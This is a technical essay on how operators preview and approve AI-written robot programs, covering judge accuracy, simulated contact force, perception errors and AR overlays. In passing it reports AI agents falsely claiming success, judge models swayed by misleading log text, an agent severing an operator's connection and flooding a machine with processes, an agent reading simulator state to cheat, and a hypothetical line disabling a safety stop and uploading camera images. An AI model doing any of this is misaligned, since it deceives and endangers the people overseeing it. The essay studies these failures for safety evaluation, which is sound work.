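Li and colleagues report that the best of 13 models reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77 on FailBench, a collection of robot attempts. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model recognises, so guessing gives 0.5. No model scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks with a lot of contact. If a judge recognises 77% of successes and 77% of failures, and 10 of 100 programs are faulty, it will pass two or three of the faulty programs and reject about 21 of the 90 good ones.

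Real judges tend to be more lenient than that. In one case from Li and colleagues, a model judged 61 of 101 failed runs to be successes. The text beside the images can also mislead a judge. When researchers added a claim to the log that the robot was making progress, models changed correct verdicts to wrong ones considerably more often than with a neutral line. A one-line warning that the log might be wrong removed most of the effect. So a judge of previews should probably not see the program's status messages, because they come from the code being judged.

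Ordinary software that checks outcomes also makes such mistakes. Li and colleagues cite an audit that found 22 bugs in seven simulation benchmarks. One success check counted a bottle as placed in the bin when the robot had knocked it off the table.

Checking each action separately, instead of judging the whole scene, did not help agents complete more tasks in tests by Bai and colleagues. Their checks used the gripper's state and camera measurements to determine whether each grasp and placement had worked, and agreed with human labels 89% of the time. Over 60 episodes, the success rate was 73% both without the checks and when the software reported failed actions to the agent. It was 67% when the software also retried failed actions automatically, and only 2 of 32 retries recovered a failed grasp.

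The checks also did little to stop false claims of success. A robot can grasp and put down every piece successfully and still put one in the wrong place. The share of failed episodes that ended in a false claim of success fell from 88% (14 of 16) to 81% (13 of 16) with reports and 75% (15 of 20) with retries. The drop with reports amounts to one episode, and the share fell with retries only because there were more failures, as the number of false claims rose by one.

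All these methods are also limited when they check a simulated run, because the real run may turn out differently. Bai and colleagues repeated five of their tasks with a real arm. Claude Code's success rate fell from 80% in simulation to 39%, and Codex's from 75% to 57%. The researchers mention noisy depth images, slipping grasps and calibration errors, and the two cameras' estimates of an object's position sometimes differed by 1.5 cm.

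Claude Code could either give the robot one action at a time and look at the result, or write programs that combined several actions. The programs are easier to approve in advance, but their success rate fell further, from 90% in simulation to 36% on the real arm. The rate for single actions fell from 67% to 42%. In one real run, a program set up three dominoes without checking the gaps between them, and Claude Code then reported that the task was done.

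## What does a preview leave out about contact and force?

A preview shows positions, so the operator can't see the difference between an arm pressing a cup onto a tray with 15 newtons and one pressing with 100. The arm is in almost the same place in both cases, but the first cup may land safely while the second may crack. Van den Brandt, van Beek and Torta (2026) note in *Visualizing Impedance Control in Augmented Reality for Teleoperation* that someone steering two real robot arms to squeeze a box also can't directly see whether the arms are touching the box or clamping it.

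### Grips that cannot fail

In a playback, the hand often holds an object only because the software attaches it. Gad built such a grip for one of the two robots in the Chalmers headset previews. The software turned each joint to its planned angle, but the robot model's physics component resisted the turning, so Gad removed that component. Without it, the fingers could not hold anything by friction. Gad moved them close to a cube, switched off its gravity and made it follow a finger pad. Parts of the fingers passed through the cube, which looked unrealistic.

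For the other robot, Gad kept the physics. Simulated motors drove the joints towards target angles, and the fingers pressed on the cube until friction held it. This kind of grip can fail. Two fingers hold up a cup only if

2 × μ × N ≥ m × g

where N is the force with which each finger presses, m × g is the cup's weight, and μ is the friction coefficient, the largest sideways force a contact can resist divided by the force pressing it together. A 300 g cup weighs 2.9 newtons, so fingers that press with 5 newtons each need a μ of at least 0.29. A dry cup may well offer that much friction and a greasy one may not. An attached cup goes along whatever the value of μ, even if the fingers close beside it.

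### How hard the cup program presses

The last loop of the cup program lowers the arm 2 mm at a time until the wrist sensor reads 15 newtons. After the cup touches the tray, each step squeezes the cup, the tray and the arm a little, as if they were springs, and adds

force per step = stiffness × 0.002 m

If the stiffness is 2,000 newtons per metre, each step adds 4 newtons. The loop takes another step only while the force reading is below 15 newtons, so the final force stays below 19. If the stiffness is 50,000 newtons per metre, each step adds 100 newtons, and the final force may reach almost 115, roughly the weight of a 12 kg object. In both cases, the preview shows the arm coming down, stopping at the tray and opening the gripper.

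At the higher stiffness, the result also depends on tiny differences in the tray's height. If the first step to touch the tray compresses the contact by 0.31 mm, the sensor reads 15.5 newtons and the loop stops. If the tray is 0.02 mm lower, the sensor reads 14.5 newtons, the arm takes another full step, and the force rises to 114.5 newtons. No scene model from a camera is accurate to 0.02 mm, so even a simulator with the right stiffness can predict only a range. Smaller steps near the tray would help. Steps of 0.1 mm would each add 5 newtons, and the loop would stop below 20 newtons.

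The stiffness in this calculation belongs to everything between the motors and the table. Springs in a row combine as

1/k = 1/k_arm + 1/k_cup + 1/k_tray

so the softest part matters most. An arm of 2,000 newtons per metre on a tray of 50,000 gives a combined stiffness of about 1,900, even with a perfectly rigid cup. A much stiffer industrial arm could press several times as hard with the same code. A preview would therefore have to copy the real arm's stiffness as well as its motion, which the simulation by Schroder and colleagues, with its raised K_P, does not.

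Stiffness can even determine whether the loop ends. If `move_down` measures each step from the gripper's actual position instead of the last target, the force doesn't build up from step to step. A blocked arm with a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre would press with 4 newtons on every step, and the loop would run forever. A simulated arm stiffer than 7,500 newtons per metre would reach 15 newtons in a single step, so the preview would show a normal release.

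### How a physics simulator computes contact

Many simulators treat objects as perfectly rigid. At every point where objects might touch, there is either a gap and no force, or contact and a force that pushes the objects apart. Friction can resist sliding with a force of up to μ times that contact force, where μ is the friction coefficient. At each time step, the simulator looks for forces that satisfy these rules at all points at once.

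Sometimes several sets of contact forces would produce the same motion. A rigid tray standing still on four feet, for example, can share its weight among them in many ways. Beker (2026), in *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics*, explains that the choice then depends on the solver, the part of the software that computes the forces. The motion in the preview may be right even if the computed force at one foot is far from the real one.

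Other simulators let objects overlap slightly and push them apart like springs. Drake, one of these, uses

force = k × d × (1 + b × v)

where d is the depth of the overlap, v is the speed at which it grows, k is the stiffness and b controls how much energy the impact absorbs. Stiff springs need very short time steps, which makes the simulation slow.

MuJoCo, a simulator that many robotics researchers use, relaxes the rules of rigid contact so that the computer can solve them quickly. Beker warns that simplifications of this kind can cause lift-off, where a sliding object rises from the surface, and creep, where an object that should stay put slowly slips. In a preview, a cup might creep down between the fingers even though the real grip would hold. *Contact Models in Robotics* (2023) surveys the compromises in each common engine.

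Simulated contact forces also depend on the time step and on the numerical method that advances the simulation. A cup that falls 10 cm lands at 1.4 metres per second. In a simulation that updates 200 times a second, it moves 7 mm between updates, so it may be several millimetres inside the tray before the simulator computes any contact force. In *GS-Playground* (2026), a simulated gripper lifted a cube and held it still, so the fingers' upward force should have equalled the cube's weight. The force swung widely around that value with one of MuJoCo's methods and stayed close to it with another.

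### Simulated contact against real contact

Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021) made the most thorough comparison of simulated and real impacts in *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, using 550 recorded throws of a 10 cm acrylic cube onto a wooden table. They tuned the friction, stiffness and damping in three simulators to match the real throws as closely as possible.

| Simulator | Average position error | Best-fitting μ |
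|---|---|---|
| Drake | 13.5 mm | 0.10 |
| Bullet | 14.9 mm | 0.36 |
| MuJoCo | 25.1 mm | 0.22 |

The researchers measured a real friction coefficient (μ) of 0.18 by tilting the surface, but none of the simulators did best with that value. The 300 g cup would need a grip of 14.7 newtons per finger at a μ of 0.10, but only 4.1 newtons at 0.36. Copying a measured friction value into a simulator therefore doesn't guarantee a good prediction of whether a grip will hold.

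Acosta and colleagues conclude that the simulators reproduce most of the motion, although a simulated cube sometimes slid where the real one bounced and settled on a different face. They also found that MuJoCo's impacts lasted longer and had lower peak forces. A 300 g cup that lands at 1.4 metres per second loses 0.42 newton-seconds of momentum as it stops. The average force is 210 newtons if it stops in 2 milliseconds and 21 newtons if it takes 20 milliseconds. The cup ends up standing in the same place either way, but only the larger force is likely to chip it.

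In *Proprioceptive Finger Force Estimation for Reliable Box Manipulation*, Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a robot finger tap a surface three times, both in MuJoCo and in reality, with the same commands and controller settings. The simulated force was off by 5.3 newtons (root-mean-square), about a third of the threshold in the cup program. The test is too small to establish a general error rate, but it shows that a simulation can get the force wrong even when its commands match the real robot's.

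Cha and colleagues also tested what happens to a cardboard box when a robot with two five-fingered hands puts it on a shelf. With fixed finger commands, the robot placed the box successfully in all ten trials but opened its taped seam in three. A playback would have shown ten good placements. When the software estimated the force on each finger and adjusted the grip, all ten boxes stayed intact, though the difference is small enough that it could be chance.

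The controller setting made a larger difference. The team changed how stiffly the fingers followed their commands while keeping the arm motion and the force threshold the same. At half the normal stiffness, the robot placed four of ten boxes. At one and a half times the normal stiffness, it placed nine but damaged two of the ten. An operator who watched the planned motion could not have told these settings apart.

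Small position errors matter most between stiff parts, where a small displacement causes a large force, as in the cup loop at 50,000 newtons per metre. Schempp, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *LABIT*, compared the forces on a real arm and in MuJoCo for four assembly steps, such as fitting a gear wheel and screwing two housings together. They moved the simulated gripper at the speeds recorded on the real arm, but small position errors still meant the parts first touched at slightly different points.

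Tuning a simulator to one object can bring the simulated forces close to the real ones. In *ContactBench 1.0* (2026), researchers adjusted the stiffness and initial tension of simulated door-handle springs, and the simulation reproduced the force curves of handles with three different springs. *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (2026) describes a similar calibration for a robot arm that pushes on a care manikin's forearm and abdomen, where the calibrated curves followed the measured ones. The researchers note that they reused the forearm settings for the upper arm without checking them against real pushes there.

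Settings that work in one simulator can also fail in another. In *Genie Sim Benchmark*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) took commands recorded from real grasps and replayed them in several simulators. They tuned the contact settings for a sponge in MuJoCo, then used them in PhysX, the physics engine in Isaac Sim. The sponge's average position error rose from 25.5 to 524.6 mm because the gripper no longer lifted it. Contact settings chosen for PhysX solved the problem.

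The same team still found that simulated results can predict real ones well. Across 22 pairings of a robot with a task, the simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.97 and differed by 0.04 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Neural networks trained on real-robot data controlled the robots, so the match might be different for generated programs. Each score also averages many attempts, whereas an operator usually judges one run. The team had no real contact-force data, so the agreement covers task success but not how hard the robot pressed.

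### Failures that happen only in the simulator

A simulator can also make a correct program look faulty. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated robot that put a can into a basket and let go. In one time step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second although the robot wasn't touching it, and the can flew out of the basket.

The cause was an error in PhysX's collision detection, which registered an overlap of about 2 cm between the can and the basket's thin wall when they weren't touching. The engine then pushed them apart within one 4-millisecond step. Removing the median overlap of 21.5 mm in that time requires a speed of 5.4 metres per second. This happens between two video frames, so an operator would see the can fly out but not why, and might reject a good program.

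The researchers examined five tasks in which a robot puts objects into thin-walled containers or stacks bowls. Of one control system's 44 failures, 40 contained an artifact of this kind. When they replayed those 40 and slowed the false push, 21 succeeded, so the artifact probably didn't cause all the failures. With the error in PhysX fixed, the system succeeded in 98 of 100 new attempts, up from 89.

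Another artifact can make a correct release look like a failure. In a different set of simulated tasks, Zhou, Wu and colleagues used a rule to find objects that moved with a gripper after it opened. The rule flagged 179 of 4,800 attempts. The team checked 20 of these by eye, and in 10 the object had stuck to the open gripper or passed through it.

### What a physics dry-run does catch

A physics dry-run is most dependable when gravity and shape decide the outcome, as with Schroder and colleagues' bowl at the edge of the box. If the cup program sets the cup down with its centre of mass beyond the edge of the tray, the cup tips over at any friction value. The simulator also shows the arm knocking over a bottle if the bottle is in the scene model. The suction gripper in the previous section made the same kind of geometric error when it released its box too low.

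Damage is harder to see in a simulated run. If `open_gripper()` runs before the descent, the operator can see the cup fall 10 cm, but a rigid simulated cup can't break. It may land upright on the tray and make the run look successful, so the operator has to notice the fall.

Slipping, jamming and breaking depend on friction, stiffness and strength, for which the software usually has to use guessed values. A dry run that shows a cup staying in the grip is therefore weaker evidence than one that shows the cup tipping off an edge.

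### Ways to show force

A headset can show force as a distance. Van den Brandt and colleagues used controllers that make each robot arm behave as if a rubber band connected it to a target. The person steers the target, and if a box blocks the arm, the band stretches and the arm pushes harder. The headset drew the target as a blue disk and the stretch as a line. Seventeen people moved a 635 g box with two robot arms, with and without these graphics. Lifting, which requires squeezing the box with the right force, was 24% faster with the graphics (p = 0.01), while sliding the box along the table took about as long either way.

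Workload and usability ratings hardly changed, and eight participants said that the disks sometimes blocked their view of the robots or the box. Participants were steering live and could correct their grip at once, which an operator can't do in a preview. Van den Brandt and colleagues mention earlier displays that showed force as a bar graph in robotic surgery and as three arrows in a polishing-like task.

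A dry run could draw the same line, but its length would be misleading across different robots because it depends on the arm's stiffness as well as the force. The arms in the experiment had a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, so a force of 15 newtons gives a line 7.5 cm long. At 50,000 newtons per metre, the same force gives a line 0.3 mm long, which is too short to notice. Forces would be easier to compare if they were shown as a colour or a number.

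*RoboSimStudio* (2026) lets people feel the force instead. The operator steers the simulated robot by moving a small replica arm, and motors in the replica resist when the simulated robot hits something. Its developers added this because contact is hard to judge by eye. The resistance could help an experienced person notice an implausible simulation, but the operator feels the force the simulator calculates, including its errors.

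A display could also compare the force with a limit. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) gives a limit of 140 newtons, based on the safety standard ISO 10218-2:2025, for contact in which a robot presses on a person. The cup program's 115 newtons would be below this limit but might still break the cup. The limit also needs a margin. In 60 measured impacts at 0.4 metres per second, the average force was 98 newtons with a standard deviation of 44, so many impacts came close to or exceeded the limit.

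A simple formula may not predict impact force accurately enough to show in a preview. Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2020), in *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, found that the impact force of two robot arms varied by more than 100% depending on the location in the workspace. Formulas in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 overestimated some forces and underestimated others. A later study of that specification, *ISO/TS 15066* (2022), found underestimates of more than 100 newtons for two robots at one test position.

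Showing a range would be more honest. The software could repeat the dry-run with several values for friction and stiffness and report where the result changes. For the cup program, it might display "final force 15 to 115 newtons" and "the cup slips if μ is below 0.29". An operator may not know what μ is, so the second message should read "the cup may slip if it is wet or greasy", which the operator can check by looking at the cup. None of the experiments above tested whether a force display helps people decide if a program may run.

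## What does a preview show when the robot has perceived the scene wrongly?

Suppose the camera software records the cup 4 cm closer to the robot than it really is. The scene model now holds the wrong position, and the preview draws the virtual cup there. When the program calls `find("cup")`, it receives that same position, so the virtual arm reaches for exactly the spot where the virtual cup stands. The operator sees a perfect grasp, because the error cancels out:

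gap in the preview = recorded position − recorded position = 0 cm

gap on the real shelf = true position − recorded position = 4 cm

The cup is 80 mm wide, so the middle of the real gripper comes down over the cup's near edge. The fingers close from the left and right and either miss the cup or squeeze its curved edge and push it away. Unless `pick` checks what the gripper is holding, the program continues. The arm moves its empty gripper over the tray and lowers it until the fingers press on the tray with 15 newtons. Then the gripper opens, and the program ends without an error message.

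Real systems fail because of mismatches between the simulated scene and the real one. In *CoEnv* (2026), coding agents test programs for several robot arms in a simulated copy of the scene. One of three recurring kinds of failure was a remaining difference between simulated and real positions at the moment of grasping or placing. *SIMPACT* (2025), which also uses simulation to plan actions, traces most of its perception failures to reconstructing an object's 3D shape from a single camera view.

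A preview on a screen and an AR overlay treat such errors very differently:

| Error in the scene model | Playback or dry-run on a screen | AR overlay |
|---|---|---|
| The cup is 4 cm from its recorded place | A perfect grasp | The virtual gripper closes beside the real cup |
| The sugar jar has the label "cup" | The arm picks up a cup | The virtual gripper goes to the real jar |
| A bottle is missing | The arm moves through empty space | The virtual forearm passes through the real bottle |
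| A reflection on the table counts as a cup | The arm picks up a cup | The virtual gripper closes above the bare table |
| The cup is wider than its recorded size | The fingers fit around it | The virtual fingers sink into the real cup |

### Checks that share the error

A physics dry-run doesn't help with perception errors, since the simulator calculates gravity and friction for the virtual cup at its modelled position. Automatic checks have the same weakness if they use the same scene model. The handwritten scene file in Kim and colleagues' system also supplies the objects for the collision check, so the check still returns "OK" if somebody has since moved a bottle into the arm's path. Kim and colleagues suggest adding checks that compare the sensed scene with the simulated one, which would catch an outdated file.

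Wrong labels cause the same problem. Gauthier and colleagues put a plastic toy in a room, changed its label in the robot's map to "bomb", and asked for a plan to carry it to a laptop and activate it for a film scene. The language model that acts as judge rightly rejected the resulting plans as unsafe, but it did so because of the label, since the toy was harmless. If the map had labelled a dangerous object as a toy, the judge would have had little basis for rejecting the plan.

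A scene from a live camera is more current than a handwritten file, but it can go wrong from one minute to the next, as Schroder and colleagues found when daylight disturbed their detector. Their participants sat in front of the real arms and table, so they could have compared the table with the screen. That comparison makes a missing bowl easy to notice, but a bowl shown 4 cm out of place is much harder to spot. The researchers kept the detector working as well as they could, so their study provides little evidence about how operators cope when it fails. Because their software corrects the gripper's coordinates from the camera data, it could also override a user's correct description of where the bowl is.

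Some perception errors are visible in the preview. Gauthier and colleagues rebuilt a table from a single camera image, and the virtual tabletop had bumps and holes where the software had separated the objects from the table badly. An operator who sees a hole in a table knows the scene model is wrong. A tidy 3D model from a library gives no such warning, so a more polished preview can be harder to judge. *SyncTwin* (2026) describes a system that tracks objects live and draws on a stored memory of objects, because a single camera often captures only fragments of their shapes. This gives the motion planner a better model of the obstacles, but the operator also needs to know which surfaces the camera measured and which came from memory.

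### Looking at the real cup

The AR overlay exposes the 4 cm error because the operator sees the real cup directly, not through the robot's camera or scene model. An on-screen preview can also expose some errors if it shows a live camera image beside the virtual scene, provided the error doesn't affect the image too. If the detector mislocated the cup, the image will show the mismatch. But if the software has the wrong camera position and projects the image onto the virtual table, the cup in the image will shift along with the virtual cup, and the two will match.

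Even with an overlay, the operator's viewpoint affects how visible the gap is. If the operator's eyes are 1 m from the cup horizontally and 60 cm above the shelf, a sideways gap of 4 cm spans about 2 degrees, roughly the width of a thumb at arm's length. A gap of the same size along the line of sight spans only about 1 degree, and less if the operator bends down. The operator should therefore look from the side as well as the front. A movable viewpoint also helps software that judges a simulated run. In one version of *CoEnv*, the average success rate fell from 50% to 30% without the tool for moving the camera, mainly because the arms blocked the view of the contact points.

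Registration errors limit what the overlay can reveal. The gap that the operator sees combines two errors:

visible gap = error in the scene model + error in registration

An error in the scene model and a registration error in the headset can cancel out in the preview if they are in opposite directions. If the scene model puts the cup 4 cm too close to the robot and the headset draws everything 4 cm too far from it, the virtual gripper closes around the real cup, and the operator approves a program that will miss. A registration error alone can make a good program look wrong.

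*Immersive Robot Programming Interface for Human-Guided Automation and Randomized Path Planning* (2024) gives an idea of how large the registration error might be. In a motion-capture laboratory, people placed a virtual tool over a 3D-printed copy of the end of a robot arm and then guided the real arm there. The researchers measured how far the real gripper was from the copy along two of the three axes. The average error was about 1 mm along each, with a standard deviation of about 5 mm.

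With errors of that size, a 4 cm gap would clearly indicate an error in the scene model, but a 1 cm gap would be only two standard deviations and could come from the alignment. Yet 1 cm can matter. If the gripper opens to 100 mm, the 80 mm cup leaves 10 mm on each side, and a larger sideways error can bring a finger down on the rim. An overlay can therefore expose gross mistakes but can't reliably confirm that a tight grasp will work. If the headset has drifted by several centimetres, as the one at Brown did, the overlay can't be trusted even for gross mistakes.

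The operator can tell the two errors apart by comparing the virtual arm with the real one before the preview starts. If the arms match near the shelf, any remaining gap at the cup comes from the scene model.

This comparison is impossible if the real robot isn't there. In *RUMI* (2026), people demonstrate tasks with a handheld gripper while a headset shows a virtual version of the robot that will later repeat them. The software uses the same registration to place the virtual robot and to convert the recorded motion into the robot's coordinates. If the registration is 2 cm off, the virtual gripper should still follow the handheld one, because the error cancels out in the picture. But the real robot would repeat the motion 2 cm away from where the person demonstrated it.

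### Readings that come after the preview

Both kinds of preview use the scene as the software recorded it beforehand. But the cup program's camera is on the wrist, and a program may call the detector again after the arm has moved. An overlay can't show errors in those later readings.

*Object-Centric Residual RL for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real VLA Enhancement* (2026) describes four perception errors on a real arm that uses live estimates of an object's position. In the first, the estimate was wrong from the start, and in the second, it drifted while the arm was moving an object. In the third, the software lost track of a cube when the closing gripper hid it. In the fourth, the software mistook a reflection on the table for the cube. All these estimates passed the system's confidence check, so a warning based on the detector's own confidence wouldn't have helped.

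An operator looking at an overlay at the start could have noticed the offset, and also the reflection if it was already there. The drift and the hidden cube arose only because the arm moved, so catching them requires a check during the run, such as measuring how far the fingers have closed. If the fingers meet, there is no cup between them.

### Displays of what the robot has detected

A preview could also show the scene model directly, for example by outlining every detected object over the real workspace. Programmers already use displays like this to find errors. In *Advancing the Design of Visual Debugging Tools for Roboticists*, Ikeda and Szafir (2022) asked 24 people with robotics experience to program a small wheeled robot to drive up to a box with a QR code on it. The box stood in front of the robot in the first task, and the robot had to search the room for it in the second. Eight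 people used RViz, eight a flat overhead map, and eight a HoloLens headset. All three displays showed where the camera detected the code, where the robot's map placed it, and where the robot was according to its software.

Eleven of the 24 participants said the display helped them understand or check the robot's perception. One headset user found that the robot's estimate of its own position was wrong and that the robot needed a restart. On the first task, six people succeeded with RViz, five with the headset and four with the flat map, which is too small a difference to rank the displays. Five people in each group completed the harder second task. No group worked without a display, so the experiment can't show how much any of them helped. Eight participants, though able to read the code, also asked to see the robot's whole planned route before it moved.

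When a list of detected objects includes no bottles on a shelf, the operator can't tell from the list whether the shelf is empty or outside the camera's view. People tend to misjudge what the camera can see because they assume a robot's view is as wide as their own. Wang, Phatak and colleagues (2026), in *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality*, tested this problem with Pepper, a humanoid robot whose camera covers only 54.4 degrees from left to right, compared with more than 180 for a person.

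Forty-one people built a toy aeroplane with tools from a table in front of the robot. For each tool, they had to decide whether Pepper could see it. If so, they asked the robot to hand it over, and if not, they said they would fetch it themselves. A headset showed the limits of the robot's view in different ways:

| What the headset drew | Correct decisions | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 9.6 s |
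| Deeper eye sockets | 85% | 11.0 s |
| Blocks beside the eyes | 71% | 9.5 s |
| Panels from the eyes to the table | 81% | 6.6 s |
| Blocks on the table at the edges of the view | 95% | 11.4 s |

Without an indicator, about a third of the people were wrong. The blocks on the table worked best, probably because they marked the boundary right where the tools lay. Each person made one decision per design and saw only one of the last two designs, so the figures for those two are based on about 20 decisions each. The researchers also compared each design with guessing rather than with no indicator, so the ranking is less certain than it looks.

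Four people misread the panels, which marked what the robot couldn't see. The HoloLens adds light to the scene and can't cover a real object, so the tools behind the panels remained visible. They took the panels for beams of vision and concluded that the robot could see the tools inside them. Confidence was about the same with every design and with no indicator, from 5.3 to 6.2 on a seven-point scale. For an operator's preview, the safest choice is probably to mark the unseen part of the shelf itself, with a label such as "not checked".

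*Mixed Reality Outperforms Virtual Reality for Remote Error Resolution in Pick-and-Place Tasks* (Kumar, Simangunsong and colleagues, 2025) also used a boundary on the table, which marked the area that the gripper's camera covered. Twenty-one people steered a distant arm to collect six scattered cubes, and the virtual scene contained only the cubes that this camera had detected. People worked faster and found the job less demanding when the virtual robot stood on a real table than when they saw a fully virtual scene or only the camera images. The real table was the participant's own, in a different area from the robot, so it gave people a sense of space but couldn't show them a cube the detector had missed. They needed images from a second camera for that. An operator who approves a program remotely also needs camera images to find missed objects, whatever headset they wear.

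### Letting people correct the scene

An operator who spots an error can reject the program, but a new program built on the same scene model would fail too, so the operator needs a way to correct the scene. In *Happily Error After* (Wozniak, Stower and colleagues, 2023), 56 people corrected scenes for a real Franka arm. The researchers put a toy hammer, screwdriver and banana on a table and made the software miss one of them each time. Participants compared the virtual scene with live camera images, one of which was projected onto the virtual table, and added the missing toy from a menu. They then watched the virtual arm pick it up and sent the same motion to the real arm.

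Every participant used both a virtual-reality headset and a screen, with one practice round and three further rounds on each. In the practice round, adding the missing toy took 81 seconds on average with the headset and 35 seconds on the screen. Over the next three rounds, people became significantly faster with the headset but not with the screen. They also had to add the toy more often on the screen, about three times in the practice round compared with about once with the headset. Most preferred the headset.

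The accuracy of the corrections is the bigger concern. In practice, the virtual toy ended up an average of 5 cm from the real one with the headset and 4 cm with the screen, and the two didn't differ significantly in the later rounds either. The researchers warn that this measure is rough because it compares the centres of boxes around the objects. Still, the error is as large as the one in the cup example, so people who correct a scene by hand could replace a missing cup with a misplaced one. Many participants also moved toys that the software had detected correctly, to improve their positions.

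It would be better for the person to point out which object is missing and roughly where it is, and for the software to find its exact position in the camera image. The experiment also does not show whether operators would notice an error unprompted, because one toy was missing in every round and participants knew their task was to correct errors.

Ribeiro, Shaheer and colleagues (2025), in *Human Interaction for Collaborative Semantic SLAM using Extended Reality*, found a similar strength in people's corrections on the scale of a building. Their headset shows the map that a walking robot has made, and the wearer selects four walls to mark a room the software has missed. With these corrections, the share of rooms on the map rose from 38% to 95%. The researchers had identified the true rooms by inspection, so it's unsurprising that a person's choices agreed with theirs. The measured positions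 of the walls improved by at most about 1%, but the wearers had no tool for moving walls.

The software gives a room marked by a person more weight than its own estimates. This makes sense if people are usually right, but a wrong selection can spread errors through the map, so the headset requires confirmation first. A robot preview should also require confirmation of each correction, then rerun the program so the operator can see whether the arm still reaches the cup and whether its new path is clear.

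### Previewing several possible scenes

Instead of one scene that may be wrong, the software could simulate several that fit what the camera recorded. Hu, Chandirasekar and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Physics Digital Twin for Human-Robot Interaction*, do this for an object's mass, friction, centre of mass and bounciness. An AI model estimates each property from an image and says how confident it is, and the software turns this into a range of plausible values. It then simulates placing the object at many points, each time with different values from those ranges, and averages how much unwanted motion follows:

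risk at a point = average over all simulated scenes of the extra motion after release

The user sees the result as a coloured layer over the virtual table, from blue for stable places to red for unstable ones. One computer simulated 1,024 combinations of place and properties in 2.2 seconds. Each simulation covered only the release of an object and less than half a second of motion, so simulating a whole robot program as many times would take longer. A full map of the table took about 4.4 minutes, while a quick check of seven nearby places took about half a second.

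Hu and colleagues don't vary the objects' positions, but their method would allow it. For the cup program, the software could place the virtual cup at 100 slightly different points and count the successful grasps. If the sideways error in the cup's position has a standard deviation of 5 mm, the cup will be within the gripper's 10 mm margin in about 95 of the 100 scenes, but if the standard deviation is 15 mm, it will be within the margin in only about 50. The preview could show all 100 cups as a faint cloud, with the failed grasps in red, so that an operator with no knowledge of statistics would see that the grasp is unreliable.

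Software can also use the spread to reject plans. *VPTwin* (2026) describes a model, trained partly on simulated failures, that uses randomised simulation runs to predict a video of what a robot's action will lead to. When this model checked plans, it no longer accepted ones that then failed, and the real robot succeeded more often than with plans checked only in simulation. The system assumes that its camera positions are exact. If they aren't, all the simulated scenes will be wrong in the same direction.

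The cloud of cups has the same weakness. If the detector reports a standard deviation of 5 mm but is wrong by 4 cm, the true position is eight standard deviations away, and none of the 100 scenes will include it. If the software has mistaken a reflection for a cup, the cloud would form around the reflection. For mistakes like these, the preview needs to show different interpretations of the scene, such as one for each object on the shelf that might be the cup.

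There appears to be no published test of whether operators make better decisions when they see several possible object positions. The closest work studies people informing the robot instead. *Uncertainty Expression for Human-Robot Task Communication* (2025) compared three ways for people to tell a robot where an object might be, and found that ranking the likely places was the easiest and fastest. An approval screen could similarly show the two or three most likely cups and ask the operator to choose. Someone standing at the shelf could quickly rule out a reflection.

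## What about code that the previewed run never reaches, or that moves nothing?

A preview shows one run, which follows one path through the program. If the cup is in plain view, the preview skips the sweep along the shelf, which would take the arm past everything else there. A user who approves the program after this preview also approves the sweep without having seen it.

Each yes-or-no condition doubles the number of possible paths, so a program that checks whether each of ten objects is dirty before putting it away has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths. At 40 seconds per run, watching them all would take more than 11 hours.

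Most of these paths repeat the same motions in new combinations, so choosing the runs carefully helps. If every object is dirty in one run and clean in the next, the operator sees both outcomes of all ten checks. Six well-chosen runs can show all four combinations of outcomes for every pair of checks. But some faults appear only after a longer chain of events. For example, the toy-collecting program from the first section goes wrong only in a third room.

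### How many runs show a rare branch?

If nobody chooses the runs, the operator depends on chance. Suppose a branch runs with probability p each time. The chance that it appears at least once in n independent runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a branch runs 1% of the time, ten previews have about a 10% chance of showing it at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 0.096). A 95% chance takes 299 previews, or about 3/p for any rare branch that runs with probability p.

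By the same arithmetic, a few clean runs prove little. If a program failed in 26% of runs, ten previews would still all succeed about 5% of the time.

The formula also assumes that the runs differ. Li and colleagues point out that a deterministic simulation reproduces the same run when it uses the same seed, the number that sets its random starting conditions. Replaying the cup preview ten times therefore counts as one run. Moving the virtual cup wouldn't help either if `find` copies the cup's position from the scene model, because the sweep would then never run in the preview, however often the real detector fails.

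### Code for when things go wrong

Error-handling and retry code runs least often because only a failure triggers it, and previews remove many causes of failure. In a playback, the software attaches the cup to the gripper, so `pick` can't fail and a line such as "if the gripper is empty, try again" never runs.

On the real robot, that line runs after the first attempt has disturbed the scene, so the cup may be lying on its side or standing closer to the edge. If each retry also lowers the gripper by 5 mm, then on the third retry the fingers go 15 mm lower than in any motion the operator has watched, and they may press on the shelf.

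The way people set up tests can hide the same code. Li and colleagues warn that resetting only to convenient starting states removes the states in which a program most needs testing. An operator who tidies the shelf before each preview removes such states too.

### Lines that move nothing

Some statements run in every preview and still leave no mark on it. Suppose the language model had put these three lines at the top of the cup program:

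```python
arm.set_max_speed(1.5)
arm.stop_on_contact = False
upload(wrist_camera.image(), "backup-server")
```

The first line raises the speed limit to 1.5 metres per second. If the arm never moves faster than 0.5 in the cup program, the preview looks the same with either limit. But if the new limit stays in force afterwards, the next program may run three times as fast as this one. The second line switches off the stop that halts the arm when it hits something unexpected. The arm hits nothing unexpected in the preview, so the operator sees no difference, but the stop will no longer protect a person who later reaches into the shelf. The third line sends a picture of the room to another computer.

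Whether a program can do these things depends on the functions that the robot and its computer offer. Where it can, the preview itself may be a risk. Although the arm on the screen is virtual, the program really uploads the picture unless the software blocks the upload during a dry-run. Code can also do harm without moving a robot. Li and colleagues describe a trial in which a coding agent ended the operator's remote connection to a computer and then overloaded the machine with endlessly multiplying processes.

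A program can also gain an unfair advantage from a line that moves nothing. In another experiment that Li and colleagues cite, the researchers disqualified two of an agent's solutions for reading the simulator's internal state or searching exhaustively. A program that took the cup's position from the simulator's memory would grasp the cup perfectly in the preview, but it couldn't get the position that way on the real shelf.

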